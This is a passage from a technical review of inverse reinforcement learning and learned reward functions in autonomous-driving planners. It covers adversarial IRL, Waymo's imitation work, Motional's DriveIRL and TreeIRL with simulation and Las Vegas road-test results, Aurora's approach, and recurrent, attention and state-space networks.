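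A neural reward is also harder to inspect. With a single unit, an engineer can read off that the driver dislikes gaps under 8 metres and will brake 2 metres per second squared harder to avoid losing one more metre. In a network with hundreds of units, each unit feeds many others and no single weight corresponds to a preference. The engineer can still vary one input and see how the reward changes, but the result may not hold in a different scene.

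### Separating human from generated driving

Adversarial IRL avoids summing over all trajectories by training two networks against each other. A policy drives in a simulator, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given action came from the human and not from the policy. The discriminator has a special form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)].

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and f is the network that will provide the reward.

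1. Collect demonstrations, and start with an untrained f and an untrained policy.
2. Let the policy drive in the simulator and record its states and actions.
3. Mix equal numbers of demonstrated and generated actions, and adjust f so that D is high for the demonstrated ones and low for the others.
4. Give the policy the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), which equals f − ln π, and improve it by reinforcement learning.
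5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until D can no longer separate the two sources, then keep f.

Suppose that in some situation the human brakes gently eight times in ten and hard twice, while the untrained policy does each half the time. The best discriminator gives gentle braking a D of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62, and hard braking 0.29. The policy's rewards are then 0.47 and −0.92, so it learns to brake gently more often. Once it matches the human, D is 0.5 for both actions, but f is still ln 0.8 for gentle braking and ln 0.2 for hard braking, so f still ranks gentle braking higher.

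Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses the same contest with an unrestricted discriminator. When training succeeds, its D also settles at 0.5 everywhere and no longer ranks actions, so GAIL produces a policy but no reusable reward. Adversarial IRL has the advantage of keeping a ranking in f, but this advantage is limited. In the example, f is only the logarithm of how often the human chose each action. That frequency depends on the consequences in that particular traffic as well as on the driver's wishes, so f might rank actions badly on other roads.

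*Human-like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving via Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested both methods on simulated lane changes. At each step, the ego vehicle chose which gap to aim for and whether to start moving across. The researchers also built an augmented version that fed four hand-written signals into the discriminator's last layer: +15 for success, −30 for a crash, −1 for entering another car's safety margin and +0.3 for moving sideways. Training determined the weight of each signal.

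| Method | Successful lane changes | Steps spent deciding | Steps spent changing lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, hand-written reward | 46% | 129.8 | 54.9 |
| GAIL | 95.5% | 77.4 | 55.6 |
| Adversarial IRL | 99% | 67.5 | 52.5 |
| Augmented adversarial IRL | 100% | 65.6 | 58.3 |
| Expert | 100% | 67.7 | 58.2 |

Wang and colleagues rate the augmented version best on every measure, although plain adversarial IRL came closer to the expert's decision time. The large difference is between imitation learning and reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward. The expert was a rule-based driver in the simulator, so the study shows that the method can recover a program's behaviour, which is probably more regular than a person's. Wang and colleagues call the learned reward potentially useful in other environments, but they report results only for the policy, in the same lane-change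 task.

### Adversarial imitation at Waymo

Waymo used the version of adversarial imitation without a reusable reward on a much larger scale. In *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022) trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of expert driving by the company's vehicles in San Francisco. A search over a lane map chose the route, and the policy produced the motion along it. The simulator was differentiable, so the discriminator's signal could pass back through the simulated seconds to the earlier action that had caused a problem. The team also added a behaviour-cloning term at half the weight of each adversarial term.

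The combined policy stayed on its route, on the road and clear of collisions in 98.2% of 82,198 ten-second segments, compared with 94.2% for behaviour cloning alone and 98.6% for a playback of the expert's driving. The policy's overall score was close to the expert's even though it collided far more often (0.77% of segments against 0.05%), partly because it left its assigned route less often (0.69% against 1.07%). Some of the policy's collisions may be artefacts of log replay.

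Bronstein and colleagues then gave the policy routes that the expert had not taken. On the 18,593 segments with an alternative route, success fell from 97.1% to 89.7% and collisions rose from 0.67% to 4.41%. In a separate set of 4,406 busy segments, also with new routes, they replaced the eight nearest road users with simulated ones that could react. Collisions fell from 14.1% to 7.3%, so roughly half the collisions in these scenes depended on whether other road users responded to the ego vehicle.

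### Scoring a plan when other drivers react

The same problem affects a planner that scores candidate trajectories. Suppose the ego vehicle needs to merge into a gap that is slightly too short. If the planner uses one forecast for all candidates, and in that forecast the car behind holds its speed, every merge ends in a predicted collision. The planner then waits for a gap that may never appear in dense traffic, even though a real driver behind might have slowed down. A conditional prediction model avoids this by making a separate forecast for each candidate. It estimates the probability of the other road users' future motion given their past motion, the map and the ego vehicle's plan.

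*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner built around such a model. The planner generates 10 to 30 five-second candidate trajectories from ten target speeds and up to three lanes. For each candidate, a neural network forecasts three possible joint futures for up to ten surrounding road users. The planner uses these forecasts to calculate features such as headway, sideways distance and predicted overlap with other vehicles, and adds features for speed and comfort. Huang and colleagues kept the reward a weighted sum of these features so that people could interpret it, and learned the weights with maximum-entropy IRL.

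They tested the planner on 2,246 urban scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The closest of its three most probable plans ended on average 2.78 metres from the recorded position. Car-following and lane-changing rules, which had only one attempt per scene, averaged 7.59 metres. A neural scorer with the same candidates and forecasts averaged 2.91 metres. The readable weights therefore did not reduce position accuracy in this test, although about 10,500 training scenes may be too few for a neural scorer to show an advantage.

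Conditioning the forecasts on the ego vehicle's real future reduced prediction errors by about 10% and improved the choice of plan. Conditioning increased forecasting time from 68 to 145 milliseconds when the network processed all candidates together, and to 928 milliseconds when it processed them one at a time, which is too slow for use on the road.

A harder problem is that the network learned only from plans that drivers carried out. At a junction, people often go first because they have seen the other car slow down. A model trained on these records can learn the rule "if the ego vehicle goes, the other car yields" and apply it to a driver who has no intention of yielding. Huang and colleagues report the opposite error, in which the model forecasts that other cars will not react to an unusual plan and so predicts a collision. They reasonably expect the scorer to reject such plans. But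 if the model wrongly predicts that another car will yield, a dangerous plan would look good. Their evaluation was open-loop, as they acknowledge, so it could not expose this error.

### Rewards for different drivers

Some drivers make room for a merging car and others close the gap. Social psychologists describe such differences by an angle α, the social value orientation, which sets the balance between a person's own reward and other people's:

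R = cos α × (own reward) + sin α × (others' reward).

When α is 0°, only the driver's own reward counts. At 45° the driver's and others' rewards count equally, and at 90° only others' rewards count. If slowing down lowers the driver's reward by 1 and raises the merging car's by 3, the driver makes room whenever 3 sin α exceeds cos α, which happens above about 18°.

*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) estimates this angle, α, for the cars around the ego vehicle, using Bayesian IRL to update the estimate as it receives new motion data. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a trajectory in small steps, then predicts the cars' next five seconds of motion from the recent motion, the estimated angle and the ego vehicle's plan. The system doesn't plan the ego vehicle's motion.

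On the NGSIM highway recordings, the average position error was 0.28 metres, against 0.35 for the best competing method, and the final-position error was 0.71 metres, against 0.88. These are "minimum" errors, which conventionally count only the closest of several predictions. The root-mean-square error at five seconds was much larger, at 2.85 metres. Fixing every driver's angle at 45° instead of estimating it raised the average error to 0.31 metres, and removing the ego vehicle's plan raised it to 0.32.

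The angle may not measure a social preference. In the paper's merging example, the estimate for the slower car rises from near 0° to about 135° and then falls to about 22° within roughly six seconds, although the method assumes that the orientation stays constant over short interactions. At 135° the cosine is negative, so the formula describes a driver who wants to be worse off. Zhou and colleagues interpret the high angle as strong altruism. But the car was moving at only 7 metres per second, which a queue ahead would explain just as well.

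In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue that context often changes how much a feature matters while the person's priorities stay the same. A robot arm should keep away from a hot stove but can ignore a cold one, though its owner values safety equally in both cases. To separate preference from context, their method learns an adjusted version of each feature by asking people in which of two situations the robot respects it better, and then learns one set of weights over the adjusted features. With simulated users, it needed a tenth as many questions as a standard method to reach the same accuracy. A driving version could treat a 12-metre gap on a wet road like a shorter gap on a dry one, without a separate reward for rain. However, the study did not involve driving, and the method learns from answers to questions, not from demonstrations.

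Other researchers adapt the planner to the person inside the car. In *Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning*, Menner, Berntorp and colleagues (2019) recorded four people in a driving simulator, each for 15 minutes alone and 15 minutes among seven slower cars. They estimated each person's tolerated acceleration, minimum distance and time gap, then used these values in a planner that kept its own collision avoidance. In *Human-like decision making for automated vehicles using driving style-guided inverse reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) learn one reward for each group of drivers with a similar style, which needs less data from each person. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects real control hardware to a simulated car, they report a human-likeness of 1.01 metres and an average computing time of 0.99 seconds. A car moving at 20 metres per second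 travels about 20 metres in that time. These two results don't show whether grouped rewards work better than a single shared one.

### What "human-like" measures

| Study | Source of the reference driving | Measure of likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Rule-based driver in a simulator | Success rate, time to decide and to change lane |
| Bronstein and colleagues | Waymo's vehicles in San Francisco | Collisions, leaving the road or route, progress |
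| Huang and colleagues | The car labelled "self-driving" in each recorded scene | Distance from the recorded end position, matching choice of speed and lane |
| Zhou and colleagues | Drivers on American and German highways | Distance between predicted and recorded positions |
| Liu and colleagues | Human demonstrations | A distance in metres |

Huang and colleagues took their demonstrations from the self-driving car's track because it contained no aggressive or unsafe behaviour. They describe the demonstrations as human driving, but software may have been controlling the car for some of the track.

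Wang, Bronstein, Huang, Zhou and their colleagues did not ask passengers to judge the driving. Liu and colleagues want automated cars to gain acceptance by suiting the passenger's style, but they also measure human-likeness as a distance from human driving. Learning from a passenger's own driving also assumes that people want a car to drive as they do, but someone who brakes late when driving may prefer the car to brake earlier when they are a passenger.

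Distance from the human's trajectory is a poor substitute for a passenger's opinion because small position errors can come with large accelerations. Suppose a planner follows the human's trajectory but drifts 5 centimetres ahead and 5 centimetres behind once every second. Its average position error is about 3 centimetres, far below any figure in these studies. But the passenger would feel the car speed up and brake every second, with peaks of about 2 metres per second squared, as strong as the moderate braking in the cut-in example.

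## Planners that generate, filter and score trajectories

The studies described so far tested learned rewards on recordings, in simulators or on roads without moving traffic. In 2022, Motional tested one in traffic on the Las Vegas Strip, with its DriveIRL planner and a safety driver on board. In DriveIRL, hand-written code proposes trajectories and removes the dangerous ones, then the learned reward, a network called the scorer, ranks the rest. Phan-Minh and colleagues reasoned that code can easily produce drivable trajectories and rule out obvious collisions, so they used learning only for finer choices about speed and clearance.

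### One planning cycle in DriveIRL

1. The generator projects a range of constant accelerations along the route, from a hard brake of −5 metres per second squared to a moderate acceleration of 1.5. The car is rarely exactly on the lane centre, so the generator also joins its present position to the lane with arcs of several fixed radii. The combinations usually give 50 to 150 candidates.
2. The safety filter, a hand-written check, removes any candidate that the car could not safely abandon after one second by braking.
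3. Simple formulas forecast the other road users. Cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the standard car-following formula, and pedestrians keep a constant velocity.
4. The planner calculates the features of each remaining candidate: time to collision, distance and speed relative to the car ahead, largest jerk, largest sideways acceleration, speed relative to the limit, and the planned motion joined to the past second of driving. The scorer, a small recurrent and attention network with about 88,700 trainable numbers, turns these features into a reward.
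5. The candidate with the highest reward goes to the controller.

No single candidate trajectory brakes and then speeds up again. The car can still do this because it replans within a fraction of a second, so it can follow the first part of one candidate and then the first part of another.

Phan-Minh and colleagues checked whether the generator produced good enough candidates. Over six seconds, the nearest candidate was on average about 0.31 metres from the human's trajectory, on a measure that also penalises differences in heading. The candidate the scorer chose was about 1.22 metres away, so most of the error came from the scorer's choice. Most of the loss in comfort, however, came from the candidates themselves. The human trajectories had a comfort score of 0.96, the nearest candidates 0.88 and the scorer's choices 0.85, so even a scorer that always chose the nearest candidate would have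 given a rougher ride than the human did.

### Which candidate counts as the human's choice

Like the Volkswagen planner of Rosbach and colleagues, DriveIRL trains with a substitute for the human's exact trajectory. Its label is the candidate with the smallest average distance from that trajectory.

The team also tried using the human's own trajectory as the label. In 1,000 simulated scenes, the collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.012 and the comfort score fell from 0.84 to 0.55. Phan-Minh and colleagues explain that the human's trajectory comes from a different distribution than the candidates and isn't available when the car is driving. The scorer probably learned to recognise the small irregularities of recorded motion, which don't help it choose among smooth candidates.

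The candidate nearest to the human's trajectory can also be dangerous even when the human's trajectory was safe. Suppose a driver stops one metre short of a queue. A candidate that brakes almost identically but stops a metre and a half further on is very close to the human's trajectory on average, yet it hits the last car. If training treats this candidate as the human's choice, the scorer learns that such collisions are acceptable. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore removed possibly unsafe candidates before looking for the nearest one. When they left them in, the collision rate rose from 1 to 36 per 1,000 scenes. No other change to the training labels or loss that they tested reduced safety as much. Part of the scorer's preference for safe trajectories therefore comes from a hand-written rule applied during training, as well as from the demonstrations.

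Ordinary scenes are far more common than difficult ones. The dataset has 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds each, about 556 hours in all, of which three fifths served for training. The car stood still throughout 29% of the scenarios and followed another car closely in only 6%. To keep the easy scenes from dominating, the team used focal loss:

loss = −(1 − P)² ln P,

where P is the probability that the scorer gives to the labelled candidate. Without the factor (1 − P)², a scene with P = 0.2 contributes about 15 times as much loss as one with P = 0.9. With the factor, it contributes nearly 1,000 times as much. Removing the factor raised the collision rate from 0.001 to 0.004, a difference of three scenes in 1,000. Duplicating the rare scenes in the training set worked about as well.

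When a scorer is trained with focal loss, its probabilities don't estimate how often drivers would choose each candidate. If drivers choose one of two candidates 80% of the time, ordinary maximum-likelihood training gives that candidate a probability of 0.80, but training with focal loss gives it about 0.63. The ranking stays the same, so the planner still picks the same candidate.

During training, the team also randomly shifted the car's starting position (typically by 1.2 metres along the road and 0.8 metres across it), heading and speed, to train the scorer on situations that a careful driver avoids. Without these shifts, the share of scenes in which the car came within 1.5 metres of the one ahead rose from 1.5% to 5.5%.

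### What the filter added

The final comparison used log replay on 3,000 test scenes. "Tailgating" means coming within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead.

| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort score | Progress score | Distance from human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.815 | 0.971 | 2.20 m |
| DriveIRL without filter | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.830 | 0.986 | 2.35 m |
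| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.898 | 0.987 | 4.48 m |
| Constant speed | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.992 | 0.902 | 3.96 m |

The filter reduced collisions from about nine scenes to about three, but slightly reduced comfort and progress. It also reduced tailgating from about 51 scenes to 18, a comparison based on larger numbers. The scorer's clearest advantage over the car-following formula is that it drives much more like the human. The formula was only slightly less safe than the unfiltered scorer, and its ride was smoother than that of either version of DriveIRL. The team had removed lane changes from the data, so most of the scenes are the kind that car-following formulas were written for.

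On the Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route without the filter, and the safety driver took over twice because of the car's behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the safety driver took over only in areas where the test rules required it. The team's video captions describe one sharp cut-in that the planner mishandled and another that it handled well. These drives showed that a learned reward could run on a real car in heavy traffic, but they were too short to show how safely it did so.

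### From a fixed menu to a search

Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on DriveIRL, report in *TreeIRL* that most candidates from the DriveIRL generator's fixed menu brake or accelerate too much for the scene. Sometimes none of them is suitable, or the filter removes the few that are. This is consistent with the small average distance of 0.31 metres in the earlier study, because a few scenes in which the menu fails can have little effect on an average over mostly routine ones.

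TreeIRL keeps DriveIRL's overall design but replaces its generator with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. The search builds a tree of possible futures in which each node contains the position, speed and acceleration of the ego vehicle and of the car ahead. Each branch is an action that applies a jerk of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 metres per second cubed for half a second. An eight-second plan has 16 actions, so there are about 153 billion possible sequences. TreeIRL searches this space in 400 iterations of four steps each.

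1. Selection: starting from the present state, the search moves down the tree. At each state it takes the action with the highest value of Q + 0.2√((n + 1)/(N + 1)), where Q is the action's average return so far, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and n is the number of times it has tried any action from that state.
2. Expansion: when the search takes an action for the first time, it adds the resulting state to the tree.
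3. Evaluation: from the new state, the Intelligent Driver Model drives the ego vehicle for the rest of the eight seconds, and the search adds up the rewards.
4. Backup: the search uses this total to update Q and N for every action on the path.

The square root in the first step makes the search return to actions it has rarely tried. Suppose it has tried 24 actions from some state. One has an average return of −0.2 over 20 tries, and another has −0.4 over three tries. Their selection values are 0.02 and 0.10, so the search chooses the second, whose lower average may be due to bad luck in what happened after the action. If later tries confirm the low average, the search returns to the first.

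Tree search normally ends by choosing one action. TreeIRL instead goes through the finished tree, taking the most-visited branches first, and collects the first 100 end points. It uses the Intelligent Driver Model to extend each one into an eight-second trajectory, then sends all 100 to the scorer. When one opening action is clearly better than the others, most of the tree may grow beneath it. All 100 candidates may then start with that action, in which case the scorer cannot change the first half-second.

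The search takes about 10 milliseconds on a single thread of a laptop processor, within the team's limit of 100 milliseconds. Tomov and colleagues also trained a network by reinforcement learning to guide the search. A search took 912 milliseconds when the network guided every stage. The network also made the planner more cautious, probably because it received information only about the car directly ahead and could not predict a cut-in from the next lane. The version that drove on the road does not use the network.

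### A hand-written reward inside the search

The returns in the tree come from a hand-written reward. It penalises squared jerk, squared acceleration, deviation from the speed limit, collisions, running past a red light or the goal, and coming within 2 metres of the car ahead. It also discourages stopping too far back. Its six weights range from 0.05 for jerk to 10 for collisions and clearance.

The collision penalty grows with the square of the closing speed. Before a common scaling factor, hitting a car at a closing speed of 4 metres per second adds a penalty of 160, the same as 200 half-second steps of braking at 2 metres per second squared. A bump at 0.5 metres per second adds only 2.5, the same as about three of those steps, so a planner might select it to avoid harder braking. The clearance term prevents this by adding a penalty that rises to 40 per step as the gap closes from 2 metres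 to zero. Learned rewards were meant to make extra terms like this, each with its own weight, unnecessary, and Tomov and colleagues suggest replacing the hand-written reward with a learned one in future work.

The planner then applies the learned reward. The team trained the scorer on 1,360 hours of expert driving with the same focal loss as before, but changed how they chose the label. Differences from the human's speed now count five times as much, and differences further into the future count exponentially less. Later differences count less because some of the human's actions depend on events that nobody could have predicted. For example, if a driver is waiting at a red light that turns green five seconds later, the recorded trajectory includes the start, but the label shouldn't favor a candidate for happening to match it.

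According to Tomov and colleagues, the search determines the kind of behaviour, such as slowing down, and the scorer selects the most human-like way of doing it, such as slowing gradually. This would mean that safety and progress come mainly from the hand-written reward and that IRL mainly refines comfort, but the simulations only partly support this account.

### Three sets of simulations

The first test ran 7,051 scenes from about 40 hours of human driving in Las Vegas in nuPlan, a planning benchmark and simulator. (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2023) report in *DriveIRL* that their dataset is now public as part of nuPlan.) The second used 134 difficult cut-ins from nuPlan, in which another vehicle appears abruptly a short distance ahead. The third used 717 scenes in a more detailed simulator that runs Motional's complete driving software and models the vehicle's physics. The team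 chose these scenes by hand from events that had caused problems for its cars. All three tests used log replay. "Search alone" means that the car follows the single best trajectory from TreeIRL's search, without the scorer.

| Test and measure | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,051 scenes: collision rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7,051 scenes: distance from human | 3.82 m | 3.53 m | 3.56 m | 3.75 m |
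| 134 cut-ins: collision rate | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 134 cut-ins: comfort score | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 717 scenes: front collisions per scene | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 717 scenes: excessive jerk per scene | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 717 scenes: excessive acceleration per scene | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The rates in the first row are too coarse to distinguish the planners, because a rate that rounds to 0.01 could mean anything from about 35 to 105 collisions. In the same test, DriveIRL drove more like the human than TreeIRL did and exceeded the speed limit less, while the search alone made the most progress.

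In the cut-in scenes, adding the scorer to the search reduced collisions from about 42 to about 25 but hardly changed the comfort score. The learned reward therefore contributed more to safety than to comfort in these scenes, possibly because the scorer's labels come from people who brake early for a cut-in and from candidates that avoid collisions.

DriveIRL with its filter collided slightly less often than TreeIRL in the cut-ins but gave a much rougher ride. The braking options available to each planner may explain both differences. DriveIRL can immediately choose a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. TreeIRL can change its acceleration by only 2 metres per second squared each second, so it needs two and a half seconds to brake that hard. In the earlier example of a car cutting in 8 metres ahead and 4 metres per second slower, TreeIRL's strongest braking command leaves a gap of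 2.7 metres, whereas braking immediately at 4 metres per second squared leaves 6 metres. If the car were slightly closer or slower, TreeIRL would have no gap left.

In the full-software simulations, the scorer reduced excessive jerk but slightly increased excessive acceleration. TreeIRL also spent the most time above the speed limit, at 5.0 seconds per scene compared with 3.8 for the search alone. It ran far fewer red lights than either version of DriveIRL, at a rate of 0.01 compared with 0.04. The search alone also ran far fewer, so this benefit comes from the search rather than the scorer.

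### The road tests in Las Vegas

Motional then tested all four planners on public roads in Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars. The paper's headline figure of more than 500 miles is the total for all four, and TreeIRL drove 268 of those miles. The main safety measure was the takeover, in which the safety driver resumes control because the car seems to be driving unsafely. Tomov and colleagues report miles per takeover, so the number of takeovers is the miles driven divided by that rate.

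| | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven by the planner | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.68 | 1.43 | 6.76 | 17.89 |
| Safety takeovers | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
| – to avoid hitting the car ahead | 2 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| – at traffic lights | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| – for cut-ins | 0 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| – for other reasons | 7 | 0 | 3 | 11 |

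Tomov and colleagues write that TreeIRL was about two orders of magnitude (100 times) safer on the road than DriveIRL. That figure fits only the results for takeovers to avoid the car ahead, which DriveIRL needed every 2.57 miles and TreeIRL never needed in 268.4 miles. Counting all safety takeovers, TreeIRL went about 12 times as far between takeovers as DriveIRL, 2.3 times as far as the search alone, and 2.6 times as far as DriveIRL with its filter. The mileages were too small to measure the last two ratios precisely.

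Eleven of TreeIRL's 15 takeovers fall outside the three named categories. These occurred about as often as with DriveIRL and its filter (once every 24 miles, compared with once every 29). TreeIRL's advantage therefore comes from following other cars, handling cut-ins and stopping at lights. The other 11 takeovers are the events to investigate first when assessing the planner's safety.

A takeover also depends on how nervous the safety driver is. Simulated replays showed that a substantial number of the takeovers did not prevent a collision, because none would have happened. Tomov and colleagues defend the measure as closer to what a passenger feels. DriveIRL's earlier drive on the Strip, with two takeovers in 8.8 miles, suggested a rate less than a third of the one in this test, though Tomov and colleagues regard the two results as consistent. A drive of 6.9 miles without a takeover isn't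 surprising for the version with the filter, because at an average of one takeover every 6.76 miles, it would happen about one time in three.

The scorer greatly improved comfort by the test team's count, but automatic measures found little or no difference. The team on board marked jerky driving once every 13.4 miles with TreeIRL and once every 2.8 miles with the search alone. Sudden brake taps appeared in the car's logs about once every 1.1 miles with both planners. A classifier trained on human judgements found harsh braking every 9.6 miles with TreeIRL and every 8.9 miles with the search alone. Perhaps the scorer reduced a kind of discomfort that the automatic measures miss. But the team was testing its own company's planner, and knowing which version was driving could have influenced what they marked.

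On the road, the same classifier found mild uncomfortable braking more often with TreeIRL (once every 15.8 miles) than with filtered DriveIRL (once every 17.6 miles) or unfiltered DriveIRL (once in 64.3 miles). These figures, from a table by Tomov and colleagues, contradict their statement that the road results favour TreeIRL on all metrics.

The planners also used different programs to make trajectories smooth and drivable before they reached the controller. DriveIRL used an optimiser called Lab2Car, which typically brought its total planning time to 60 milliseconds, compared with 14 when it used the simpler smoother chosen for TreeIRL. The team chose these pairings because DriveIRL had driven better with Lab2Car and the search alone had driven better with the smoother. This is fair to both planners, but it means the road test compares whole systems. Results also varied between drives. DriveIRL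 with Lab2Car braked harshly once in 40.8 miles in the test that led to this pairing. In the main test, it did so 13 times in 64.3 miles by the team's count and 15 times by the classifier's.

### How far the TreeIRL results reach

TreeIRL controls only the car's speed along the lane centre, so its search cannot produce a lane change, a swerve or a small sideways move to give a cyclist room. Adding steering would multiply the number of action sequences, and Tomov and colleagues expect that the present search would then need too many iterations. They propose guiding it with a better learned policy. The search also uses only the most probable forecast for each road user and assumes that nobody reacts to the ego vehicle, so it cannot plan a merge that relies on another driver making room.

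Motional employees designed the planner, chose the difficult scenes and ran the tests. They also compared TreeIRL in simulation with Gigaflow, a planner trained by reinforcement learning against copies of itself. Gigaflow's developers had not released code or trained weights, so Motional built its own version. This version left the drivable area in 11% of scenes and had a comfort score of 0.38, compared with 0.98 for TreeIRL. These poor results may be due to Motional's version, so they are weak evidence about the original, which Tomov and colleagues credit with the best results on several driving benchmarks.

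### Learned rewards in commercial fleets

The most explicit account of IRL in a commercial planner comes from Aurora, a company that develops self-driving trucks. In *AI Alignment*, Bagnell (2024) explains that Aurora's software proposes a broad set of behaviours many times a second, then ranks them using a reward that makes expert human driving as probable as possible. Drew Bagnell, who co-wrote the 2008 paper on maximum-entropy IRL, names that method as one of the core techniques.

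For situations that expert drivers have rarely met, Aurora supplements the demonstrations with annotators' judgements of which of two behaviours is better in a simulated scene. A common way to learn from such labels is to apply the maximum-entropy formula to each pair.

Engineers also write fixed rules for rare events, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way on a motorway. One rule forbids leaving the roadway, and another forbids causing a new collision to avoid an expected one. Bagnell says that learning what engineers can design in is slow, expensive and error-prone. TreeIRL divides the work between learning and rules in a similar way, as did Hydra-MDP. According to NVIDIA, Hydra-MDP combined knowledge from human driving and from rules, and won a driving competition in 2024.

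Aurora began commercial driverless operations in May 2025, according to *Aurora Innovation poised for sharp revenue takeoff through 2030* (Jain and Rajput, 2026). *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (Transport Topics, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the company was extending its network to ten routes but still preparing to run trucks without an observer on board. By May, Aurora (2026) expected hundreds of driverless trucks on the road within the year. Aurora's undated job notice, *Machine Learning Engineering TL, Behavior Planning*, refers to onboard planning models trained with imitation and reinforcement learning. This is compatible with Bagnell's account, since IRL is a form of imitation learning, but it doesn't confirm that the trucks still use the 2024 design.

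Motional has changed direction since DriveIRL, pausing its commercial service in 2024 to rebuild its software. In March 2025 a company representative told Tech Brew (2025) that its main focus was bringing machine learning into planning. Hu (2025) describes the resulting planner in *Technical Speaking*. A learned network proposes a limited set of trajectories, an optimisation program adds more, and a learned ranker scores them for safety, comfort and human-likeness. Like DriveIRL, the planner generates and scores candidates, but Hu doesn't call the ranker's training IRL. He describes additional training by reinforcement learning, with rewards that engineers write for safety, comfort and obeying traffic rules.

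In January 2026 Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, described a further move toward a single network that combines perception, reasoning and control (Chea, *Motional to roll dice in Las Vegas for Ioniq 5 robotaxi launch*, 2026). She also said a fully end-to-end system handles about 90% of driving but raises safety concerns in unusual situations (The Korea Herald, *Hyundai’s Ioniq 5 robotaxi is finally ready to hit the streets*, 2026). On 2 December 2026 the company began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas with nobody at the wheel (Modern Robotics, *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas*, 2026). It is unclear from these accounts whether the driverless cars use any part of TreeIRL or any reward learned by IRL.

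Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's current system, which has three connected models. The Driver generates trajectories, the Simulator provides traffic, and the Critic evaluates the driving and flags poor behaviour. The Driver learns by reinforcement learning in the simulated traffic, and a separate validation layer on board the car checks its trajectories. Waymo doesn't mention IRL or explain how the Critic was trained to recognise good driving, so it is unclear whether the Critic is a learned reward of the kind discussed here.

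Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of people driving its cars, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. When the Critic flags a mistake, the company generates an improved version of the manoeuvre for the Driver to learn from. A reward inferred from this data would mostly describe how Waymo's software already drives, as corrected by the Critic, and would reflect human drivers' preferences only indirectly.

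## Recurrent, attention and state-space networks in driving planners

The planners described so far have to process lists of varying length, such as a second of past positions, the cars in view, or the points of a candidate trajectory. Sequence networks process these lists to encode the recent history of the scene, predict what other road users will do, produce the ego vehicle's trajectory, and score candidate trajectories.

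A planner's network architecture can be chosen separately from its training objective. The same recurrent network can copy human trajectories, compute the reward in maximum-entropy IRL, or learn by trial and error from a hand-written reward. When a new planner changes both the architecture and the objective and drives better, nobody can tell which change helped. The most useful experiments therefore change only one.

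### Three ways to remember a brake light

Suppose the brake lights of the car ahead come on briefly and go off again. The input x is 1 at the first time step and 0 afterwards, and the planner needs to remember the braking. A simple recurrent network keeps a summary of the past, the hidden state h, and updates it at each step:

h_t = tanh(w·x_t + u·h_{t−1}).

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and training determines w and u. The memory of the braking fades quickly. If w is 1, u is 0.5 and the state starts at 0, the state is 0.76 after the first step, 0.36 after the second and 0.18 after the third.

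Gated recurrent networks control this fading. The two common kinds are the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). A GRU calculates a gate z_t between 0 and 1 from the present input and the previous state, then mixes old and new content:

h_t = (1 − z_t)·h_{t−1} + z_t·c_t.

Here c_t is the proposed new content. If the gate is 0.9 when the brake lights are on and 0.1 when they are off, and c_t is the input, the state is 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73. An LSTM works similarly but has separate gates for keeping old content and adding new content.

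Self-attention, the main operation in the networks known as transformers, has no running summary. It keeps every item and compares them all directly. Multiplying item i by three learned matrices gives a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, and the output for item i is a weighted average of all the values:

o_i = Σⱼ a_ij·v_j, where a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σₘ exp(q_i·k_m/√d).

Here d is the length of a query. The weights have the same exponential form as the probabilities in maximum-entropy IRL, but they only control how much item i takes from item j. Suppose the expression inside the exponential is 3 for the braking step and 0 for every other step, and the value is again the input. The output is then 0.91 at the third step and still 0.59 at the fifteenth, when the gated recurrent state has dropped to 0.21. Attention by itself ignores the order of the items, so the network also needs an encoding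 of each item's position.

A state-space model carries a hidden state forward, as a recurrent network does. In Mamba, the best-known recent kind, one component of the state follows

h_t = exp(Δ_t·a)·h_{t−1} + b_t·x_t, y_t = c_t·h_t,

where a is a negative number and Δ_t is a step size that the network calculates from the present input. A large step size clears the old state and lets the new input in, and a small one preserves the old state. With a = −1 and the standard conversion from continuous to discrete time, b_t can equal 1 − exp(−Δ_t). Step sizes of 2.3 for lights on and 0.105 for lights off then give states of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73, exactly as with the GRU.

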